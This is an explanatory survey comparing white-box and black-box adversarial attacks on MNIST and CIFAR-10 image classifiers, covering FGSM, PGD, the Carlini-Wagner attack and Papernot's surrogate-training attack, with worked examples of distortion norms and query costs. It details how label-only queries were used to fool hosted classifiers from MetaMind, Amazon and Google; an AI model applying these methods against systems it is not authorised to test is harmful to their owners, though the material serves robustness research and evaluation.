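# Comparing White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10: Success Rate, Distortion, Queries and Time

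## What the attacks may see, and how success, distortion and cost are measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually a small one, that makes the classifier assign the image to a wrong class. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which calls these "evasion attacks", two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently worked out in 2013 how to compute such changes from a model's gradients. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected 164 attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that each new attack that uses the internals outperforms its predecessors under a different experimental set-up. Whether one attack beats another depends on what the attacker could see of the model, what counted as success, how far the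 image could change, and how many queries and how much time the attack took.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel, which papers commonly scale to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one number for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into confidence scores that are positive and add up to 1:

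$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest score.

A made-up classifier sorts four-pixel images into two classes, A and B, using the logits $z_A = 4x_1 + 4x_2$ and $z_B = 4x_3 + 4x_4$. For the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the logits are 4.4 and 4.0, the confidence scores are 0.60 and 0.40, and the label is A. Lowering the first two pixels by 0.06 and raising the last two by 0.06 changes the logits to 3.92 and 4.48, the scores to 0.36 and 0.64, and the label to B. If A is the correct label, the changed image is an adversarial example.

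An attacker who can read the four weights knows which way to change each pixel. An attacker who sees only the scores has to try changes and see how the 0.60 responds. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from a small change until the label becomes B. Real networks are not linear, so even an attacker with the weights has to work in steps, but the difference in information is the same.

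### The two datasets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, recommends it to people who want to try a method on real data with little preprocessing. The original images were pure black and white, which is probably part of why a digit stays legible under quite heavy changes. The grey levels are a by-product of resizing. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier to classify than the last 5,000, so an evaluation on the first thousand uses only the easier digits, which are presumably harder to attack.

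CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images in each class. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, almost four times as many as an MNIST image. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it later became a standard benchmark for classification.

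MNIST and CIFAR-10 became the usual test sets in large part because their classifiers need little computation. LeCun and colleagues list error rates on the MNIST test set of 1.6% for a plain network with 800 hidden units and 0.95% for the small convolutional network LeNet-5. CIFAR-10 needs a larger network, but still a modest one. Attack research adds much more computation. For example, an attack that sends 10,000 inputs for each of 1,000 images runs the classifier ten million times, and a researcher may also have to train surrogate models. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, a dataset of larger images in 1,000 classes.

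### Levels of access

The target model is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool. What the attacker can get out of it falls into five levels.

| What the attacker gets from the target model | Attacks that fit | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and with them exact gradients | White-box | |
| The confidence scores of all classes | Score-based | |
| The scores of the k highest classes | Top-k | |
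| The predicted class | Label-only | Decision-based, hard-label |
| No answers before the final image | Transfer | No-box |

Everything below the first row is black-box in the usual sense. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses full access to a surrogate model to create an image, hoping that it also fools the target model. These terms have been stable for years, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still divides black-box attacks into transfer attacks and query attacks, and query attacks by whether the model returns a score vector or a label.

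With top-k access, even k = 1 gives the attacker the winning class's score as well as its label. Suya and colleagues consider top-k access the most likely setting for commercial services, which may have thousands of classes and no reason to return them all. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a service could plausibly return every score, which makes the full-score setting less artificial for them than for datasets with many classes.

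Definitions of "white-box" vary. NIST's definition requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and puts an attacker who has the parameters but not the data in a middle category, grey-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a grey-box level. The weights are enough to compute gradients, so access to the training data makes no difference for that purpose, and the definition in Dong and colleagues requires only the architecture, the parameters and any defence mechanism. Instead of redefining the terms, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a clumsier format that is harder to misread, a list of what a defender might reveal or hide: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, randomness at test time, and query access with its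 type of output.

Besides access to the target model, an attacker may have other resources before the first query. These include images like those the target model learned from, whether enough to train a surrogate or only a handful, and models that somebody else has already trained. Suya and colleagues build these into a taxonomy with four axes. They point out that a pretrained model in effect carries its training data with it, so downloading one helps even an attacker who owns no images. This matters a good deal on public datasets. If the owner of the target model trained it on the MNIST training set and the attacker trains a surrogate on the same 60,000 digits, their data overlap completely, an advantage that the term "black-box" does not suggest.

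### Untargeted and targeted goals

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model assigns any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns a particular wrong class chosen beforehand. For example, if the attack aims to have a 3 classified as an 8, it fails if the model classifies the image as a 5.

With ten classes, a targeted attack has nine possible targets, and the choice among them changes the result. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes three ways to report it. In the average case, the attacker picks the target class at random. In the best and worst cases, the attacker tries all nine and reports the easiest or the hardest, respectively. The best case is equivalent to an untargeted attack but takes nine runs instead of one. Carlini and Wagner describe the ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient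 but often less accurate version of it. An attack's targeted success rate will therefore normally be lower than its untargeted rate, so a table that sets one attack's targeted rate beside another's untargeted rate is not a meaningful comparison.

### Distortion

Distortion is the size of the change $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the image. Three measures dominate:

- $L_0$ is the number of coordinates that changed at all.
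- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The change to the four-pixel image above has an $L_0$ of 4, an $L_2$ of 0.12 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.06. The attacker could instead have lowered only the first pixel, by 0.12. That would reduce $z_A$ to 3.92, just under $z_B$ at 4.0, and flip the label again. The $L_2$ distortion would still be 0.12, but $L_0$ would drop to 1 and $L_\infty$ would double to 0.12. An attack's distortion can therefore look small in one norm and large in another, and most attacks are designed around a particular norm.

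Distortion values can be hard to compare because they depend on the pixel scale, the way changes are counted and the size of the image. A common $L_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals 8 on the original scale from 0 to 255. For $L_0$ on colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so their maximum on CIFAR-10 is 1,024, whereas counting each value separately would give a maximum of 3,072. $L_2$ grows with the size of the image. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 gives an $L_2$ of 0.28 on MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, though $L_\infty$ is 0.01 on both.

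None of these norms measures what a person would notice, and the same amount of distortion affects the two datasets differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise with an $L_\infty$ of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They also point out that an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, they report that the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that a classifier withstands more than that cannot be right.

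### Success rate at a limit

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack found a misclassified version with distortion no greater than a limit $\varepsilon$. It can only rise as $\varepsilon$ grows, so it means little unless $\varepsilon$ is reported too. Attacks that send queries also have a query limit. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it stays within the distortion limit and finishes within $n$ queries.

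Papers also differ in which images they count when calculating the success rate. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images the classifier originally got right. Cinà and colleagues divide by the number of all images and count any that were misclassified from the start as successes with zero distortion. If a classifier is 90% accurate and an attack fools it on half of the images it got right, the first formula gives 50%, while the second gives 55%, made up of the 10% already misclassified and the 45% the attack fooled. The gap is small for a good MNIST classifier but can be considerable for a defended CIFAR-10 model, since defences often lower accuracy on unaltered images.

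### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

An attack can have one of two goals. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change within a given budget $\varepsilon$ that most increases the classifier's loss (its error measure). A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes misclassification.

On the four-pixel image, a fixed-budget attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.06 would use the whole allowance and succeed in flipping the label. With a limit of 0.02, it would fail. A minimum-norm attack would instead return a distance of just over 0.025, the point where the two logits meet. Over a whole test set, fixed-budget attacks give a success rate and minimum-norm attacks give a mean or median distortion, and neither figure can be calculated from the other alone. A minimum-norm attack with no upper limit should succeed on every image, if necessary by turning it into a picture of something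 else, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting its distortion and leaving out the success rate.

The individual distances hold more information than either summary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that one minimum-norm run gives the classifier's accuracy at any limit, because the evaluator only has to count the distances that exceed it. Plotting those counts against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve that later benchmarks use. The median is the limit on this curve at which half the attacks succeed. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each limit, or a binary search on $\varepsilon$ for each image. Either kind of attack may miss a smaller change, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state in the definitions in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

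Mean distortion over successful attacks can make a stronger attack look worse, because it leaves out the images on which an attack fails. Suppose one attack finds changes of size 1 on five easy images and fails on five hard ones, while another finds changes of size 1 on the same easy images and size 3 on the hard ones. The second attack has a higher mean distortion, 2 rather than 1, only because it also succeeds on the hard images.

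The division between the two kinds of attack partly follows the level of access. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) define the label-only problem as minimising distance and the score-based problem as causing a misclassification within a fixed distance limit. A label-only attacker starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, because labels are informative only near the boundary between classes. Comparing the two families therefore requires choosing a distance limit and a query count at which to measure both.

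### Units of cost

A query is one input sent to the target model, which returns an answer. Queries are a natural unit when someone else runs the model, because the owner may charge for each one, limit their rate or become suspicious. The count excludes work on the attacker's own machine, so a transfer attack that took a day of surrogate training uses zero queries. An answer containing ten scores also counts the same as one containing a single label. An average over only the images where the attack succeeded excludes the queries used on the failures.

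A pass is one computation through a model, either forward from image to scores or backward to get a gradient. An exact gradient takes one of each. Counting passes makes it possible to compare white-box attacks with query attacks, since a query takes one forward pass. However, Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues both use "query" for either a forward or a backward pass, so 1,000 of their "queries" allow about 500 gradient steps. They count only passes through the target model, so their totals would exclude passes through a surrogate. Attacks with equal pass counts can also take different amounts of time, because backward passes usually take longer than forward ones, and passes through large networks usually take longer than passes through small ones.

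Iterations, the rounds of an attack's main loop, are the least comparable unit. Many white-box attacks use two passes per iteration, but Cinà and colleagues found others that restart several times or tune their settings inside the loop. The difference is larger with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. If an attacker does this by nudging each coordinate up and then down, one full gradient takes 1,568 queries on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could count either total as a single iteration.

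Wall-clock time covers everything, including surrogate passes and the attack's own arithmetic. Suya and colleagues favour it for transfer attacks, arguing that a real attacker wants the most successes in the time available and that the same number of iterations can take very different amounts of time. But time also depends on the hardware, the quality of the code and how many images run in parallel, so times from two papers are rarely comparable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also observe that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second, if both can be fooled at the same distortion.

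Whichever of these units is used, it matters whether the attacker does the work once or for every image. Training a surrogate is one-time work, as is making any queries to label its training images, but the attacker must compute a change for each image. If set-up takes an hour and each image takes one second, the average time per image is 361 seconds for an attack on ten images and 1.36 seconds for an attack on 10,000. Reporting only the one second of computation in effect assumes that the set-up time is spread over an unlimited number of images, and a paper that starts from a downloaded surrogate leaves out the time someone else spent training it.

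## Gradient attacks and surrogate-model attacks up to 2017

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers developed basic attacks for two levels of access. An attacker who has the target model's weights follows exact gradients to an adversarial example. In the black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target's labels, uses queries to train a surrogate model, and then runs an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate, whose weights are known.

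### The fast gradient sign method

To train a network, a computer works out how the loss changes with each weight. Carried one step further back, the same calculation shows how the loss changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

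$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the confidence score for $y$. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, and its $L_\infty$ distortion is $\varepsilon$. In the four-pixel classifier with classes A and B, darkening the first two pixels and brightening the last two raises the loss for A, so FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.06$ again changes the image from (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.44, 0.56, 0.56).

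A single crude step often fools real networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues think this is because the networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, while the $L_\infty$ distortion stays at $\varepsilon$. If every weight has size 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the output for a 784-pixel MNIST image changes by 3.9. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.14, because most of the contributions cancel.

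For a linear two-class model, FGSM is the best possible attack within its $L_\infty$ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same $\varepsilon$, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, they report an error rate of 87.15% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the 0.1 isn't a tenth of the pixel range and can't be compared directly with later CIFAR-10 limits such as 8/255.

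FGSM remains a common first attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still presents it as a simple way to make adversarial examples. It needs little computation, so it is useful for showing that a model is vulnerable. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further away.

### Projected gradient descent

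The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this on ImageNet under the name "basic iterative method". They changed each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at every step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 for a limit of 8. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the repeated version as projected gradient descent (PGD):

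$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within this range instead of from the original image. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, both on the 0 to 255 scale, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.

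The loss has many local maxima within the distortion limit, so a gradient attack could easily get stuck at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. The experiment supports this for the networks they tested, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out isolated maxima that PGD never reaches.

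FGSM alone cut the accuracy of their undefended MNIST model from 99.2% to 6.4%, which left little for extra steps to add. The extra steps matter more on a network trained to resist attacks. On such a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On the corresponding MNIST model, going from 40 steps with one start to 100 steps with 20 starts took 50 times as many passes and lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

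Mądry and colleagues made these models by adversarial training, in which PGD alters each training image before the network learns from it. With 7 steps, PGD adds seven gradient computations each time an image is used, so a much slower attack would be impractical. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes this adversarial training as the only defence that white-box attacks had not broken in an earlier evaluation. PGD is still used both to train defended models and to test them, although recent benchmarks also rank many newer gradient attacks.

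### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks that can use the whole of $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner developed the best-known early minimum-norm attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image, so the defence had stopped particular algorithms without removing the adversarial examples.

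Their attack is targeted. Given an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $t$, it looks for the closest valid image that the model assigns to $t$. "Assigned to $t$" is a yes-or-no condition that gradient descent can't follow, so the attack replaces it with a function of the logits $z$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$. While it is positive, $f$ is also positive, and following the gradient of $f$ downward reduces the difference. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ becomes flat once the two logits are equal, so raising the logit of $t$ further does not reduce $f$. A function that slopes and then becomes flat in this way is called a hinge. With a larger $\kappa$, the slope extends further, and the attack continues until the logit of $t$ exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$.

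The attack then minimises the squared distortion plus $c$ times the hinge:

$$\min_w \; \left\|x' - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The second equation keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w$ gives a valid pixel, so the attack can optimise $w$ without clipping pixels after each step. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, because it found equally good solutions faster than the other optimisers they tried.

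The constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to squared distance. If it is too small, the attack fails, as the four-pixel classifier shows. With B as the target class and $\kappa = 0$, moving each pixel by $s$ in the direction that favors B gives a squared distance of $4s^2$ and reduces A's lead from 0.4 to $0.4 - 16s$. The attack's objective is smallest at $s = 2c$, up to a limit of $s = 0.025$, where the two logits are equal. If $c$ is 0.01, the attack stops at $s = 0.02$, short of the boundary, and the label is still A. If $c$ is 0.0125, it just reaches the boundary, with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.05. Requiring a margin of $\kappa = 1$ would raise the distortion to 0.175 and the smallest sufficient $c$ to about 0.044.

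In this linear example a larger $c$ does no harm, because the hinge is flat beyond the boundary. On a real network, a large $c$ makes the early steps move too greedily toward the target class, so the attack ends further from the original image. In one MNIST experiment by Carlini and Wagner, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and always succeeded with $c$ above 1 but with larger distortions. The attack therefore runs a binary search over $c$, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, and repeats the optimisation for each value.

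They chose the hinge after trying seven loss functions on MNIST. With random target classes and the $\tanh$ substitution, cross-entropy succeeded every time, but at a mean distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the hinge on logits. Three losses computed directly from the confidence scores reached the target only 44% to 55% of the time. One of these has a lower mean distance than the hinge, 3.22, only because the mean leaves out the 56% of images on which it failed.

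Confidence scores are hard to optimize because softmax flattens them when the network is sure of its answer. For one loss, Carlini and Wagner measured a typical gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger, so no single value of $c$ suits both. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

### How many passes the attack takes

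To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, or 200,000 gradients (400,000 passes) for one image and one target class. Trying all nine wrong classes would take 3.6 million passes. They do not restate these settings for their main results, so these counts are best read as describing the attack at full strength. Most of the steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

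Later papers used far fewer steps. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) allowed up to 9 rounds of 1,000 steps and stopped a round early if the loss had not fallen for 100 steps. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used 10 rounds of 500 steps, beyond which more steps did not reduce the distortion.

| Attack and setting | Gradients per image | Passes per image |
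|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | 20 | 40 |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, one start | 40 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Chen and colleagues | up to 9,000 | up to 18,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, original loss comparison | 200,000 | 400,000 |

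"The Carlini-Wagner attack" in a results table can thus refer to runs whose budgets differ by a factor of 40. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact running times because they had written some attacks to process hundreds of images at once and others to process one at a time, which alone could change the speed by a factor of 10 to 100. They say only that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, and that theirs were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks.

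### The distortions it found

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, using networks with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Besides the $L_2$ attack, they built an $L_\infty$ version that penalises every pixel change above a gradually falling threshold. For comparison, they ran DeepFool, an untargeted $L_2$ attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. They also searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM and its iterated form succeeded. The table gives mean distortions, with success rates below 100% in brackets.

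| Attack | Norm | MNIST: easiest target | MNIST: random target | MNIST: hardest target | CIFAR-10: easiest target | CIFAR-10: random target | CIFAR-10: hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | $L_2$ | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
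| Iterated FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

In $L_2$ the improvement is large, particularly on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool's mean distortion is five times as high. In $L_\infty$ most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking many steps. Iterated FGSM's distortion is only slightly higher than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, except for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, where it is lower (0.0078 against 0.0092). Their claim to have found closer adversarial examples in every case is therefore slightly too strong. Single-step FGSM is poor at reaching a chosen class, though it usually reaches some wrong class.

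On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ distortion of 0.33 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by only about 1.5 levels out of 255, while 1.76 on MNIST changes each pixel by about 16. Rounding to whole pixel levels can undo changes as small as those on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and made small repairs where necessary. The easiest-target mean of 0.17 is also lower because the network is only 80% accurate and images it already misclassifies count as zero. If a fifth of the images were misclassified, the mean for the rest was about 0.21.

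The MNIST distances in this table don't match those in the comparison of loss functions, where the same hinge loss has a mean distance of 3.47 for random targets, compared with 1.76 here. The larger values are roughly the squares of the smaller ones, so one set may be squared distances. Either way, the two sets shouldn't be mixed.

Researchers have mainly used the attack as a demanding test for defences and to measure distances to the class boundary. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as more powerful than FGSM and often the stronger benchmark for a defence, though it needs more computation. Benchmarks that allow each attack the same number of passes now examine whether it beats newer minimum-norm attacks.

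### Why adversarial examples transfer

Transfer attacks work because an adversarial example computed on one model often fools another, even if the second has a different architecture or was trained on different images. The FGSM formula helps explain this. The perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient, so two models with the same signs at an image would produce exactly the same adversarial example. Partial agreement also helps. Suppose the target model is linear with weights of equal size, and the surrogate has the right sign on a share $q$ of the pixels. Each correct pixel moves the target's output the way the attacker wants and each incorrect one moves it back by the same amount, so the total effect is $(2q - 1)$ times that of a white-box attack. With $q = 0.6$, the effect is one fifth as large, and the attacker needs five times the distortion to match the white-box attack.

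In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) compared the gradient signs of surrogate and target models on MNIST and found that they agreed far more often than expected by chance. The agreement was concentrated near the centre of the image, where the digits are. They offered this as an intuition for why attacks transfer and left a formal account to later work.

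In an early test of transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second MNIST network on FGSM images to make it more resistant. Images computed on the second network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. Images computed on the original fooled the second network 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the 17.9% for images computed on the second network itself, so a single-step white-box attack is evidently not always the strongest one available.

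Minimum-norm attacks transfer badly because they stop just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Increasing the margin $\kappa$ improves transfer by pushing examples further past the surrogate's boundary. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training set and attacked one to fool the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$, from its lowest at $\kappa = 0$ to nearly 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate took $\kappa = 40$. A larger $\kappa$ also increases distortion, as the four-pixel example showed, so a transfer rate at $\kappa = 20$ shouldn't be paired with a distortion measured at $\kappa = 0$.

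### Training a surrogate with the target's labels

Transfer still requires a surrogate, and training one normally takes a large labelled dataset. Papernot and colleagues found a way to start from about a hundred images and have the target model label the rest. Their attacker sees only the predicted class and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send the images to the target model and record its labels.
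3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make one new image from each image in the set, using the surrogate's gradients.
5. Have the target model label the new images, train the surrogate again from scratch on the larger set, and repeat from step 4.
6. After a few rounds, run FGSM on the surrogate and send the resulting images to the target model.

Step 4 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class score with respect to each pixel. If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ the surrogate and $O(x)$ the target model's label for $x$, the next set is:

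$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(J_F(x)[O(x)]\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

The expression $J_F(x)[O(x)]$ gives the derivatives of the score for the class that the target model chose, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. If a surrogate for the four-pixel classifier has learned the right signs, and the target assigns (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to class A, the new image is (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The formula looks like FGSM, but the new image is used to train the surrogate and doesn't have to fool any model. It lies in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's label for it is likely to be informative. When Papernot and colleagues chose images with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn from them.

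Each round keeps the old images and adds one new image for each, so the set doubles. Starting from 100 images, it grows to 6,400 after six rounds. With $n$ seed images and $\rho$ rounds, the attacker needs $n \cdot 2^\rho$ labels if old labels are saved. Sending the whole set again each time would take 12,700 queries in this example instead of 6,400.

Two refinements make the process more efficient. One reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, which keeps the new images from drifting out of the valid pixel range. The other doubles the set for only a few rounds, then extends only a fixed-size random sample of it in each later round. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the label count as $n \cdot 2^\sigma + k(\rho - \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the number of doubling rounds and $k$ is the sample size. With 100 seed images, 3 doubling rounds and samples of 400, ten rounds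 require 3,600 labels instead of 102,400.

The attacker makes all of these queries during set-up, so 6,400 queries come to 0.64 per image in an attack on 10,000 images. Training the surrogate also takes computation. In the main MNIST experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs in each round. With a 100-image seed, this adds up to roughly 250,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate, fewer than the 400,000 that a full-strength Carlini-Wagner attack takes on one image. After training, each FGSM image takes two passes.

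### Attacks on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on services that trained models automatically and hid the details. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy after 36 hours. They started one surrogate from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had written with a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate on MNIST.

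Both surrogates were accurate enough for the attack to work. With FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the images from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. The trackpad result is more impressive because that attacker trained the surrogate without any MNIST images. The paper's figure of 6,400 labels applies to the 100-image seed. By the same formula, the 150-image seed behind the better-known 84.24% result needed 9,600.

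These rates cover all 10,000 test images, including those the target model misclassified even without the attack. If MetaMind's accuracy estimate holds for the test set, the attack fooled at least 83% of the images the model originally classified correctly, so excluding the others changes the rate little. The paper uses "success rate" for the surrogate's errors and "transferability" for the target model's errors, which most later papers would call the attack's success rate.

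The experiments on Amazon's and Google's services used 100 seed images and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.3. The surrogates were either neural networks or logistic regression, a linear model.

| Labels used | Amazon: neural surrogate | Amazon: linear surrogate | Google: neural surrogate | Google: linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
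| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Using more than 800 labels barely improved the linear surrogate's results against Amazon. The service's documentation indicated that Amazon's model was itself a form of logistic regression, so a linear surrogate could match it closely with little data. The model was also an easy target, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised a similar linear model's error rate to 99.9% with white-box FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Both hosted models had an accuracy of only about 92% on MNIST, well below that of a small convolutional network. The experiments showed that an attacker could fool a remote model using labels alone, but they are weaker evidence of how well the attack would work against a strong model.

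Results on a network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves were more mixed. They tried nine surrogate architectures with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and the target misclassified between 43.48% and 75.74% of the images. The best surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. Papernot and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect. That fits the results at larger distortions, where the other eight surrogates levelled off between 72% and 80%, but the range at 0.4 is wide.

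For several years this attack was the usual black-box test of a new defence. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers had used it to argue that their defences resisted black-box attacks. Its larger influence was the idea of attacking a surrogate, which remains one of the main forms of black-box attack. Newer methods often start from an existing trained model and combine it with queries.

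### Smallest distortion and success at a fixed distortion

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, so their result is how much distortion it needed. Papernot and colleagues fixed the amount of distortion and measured how often their attack succeeded. Their 84% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 100%.

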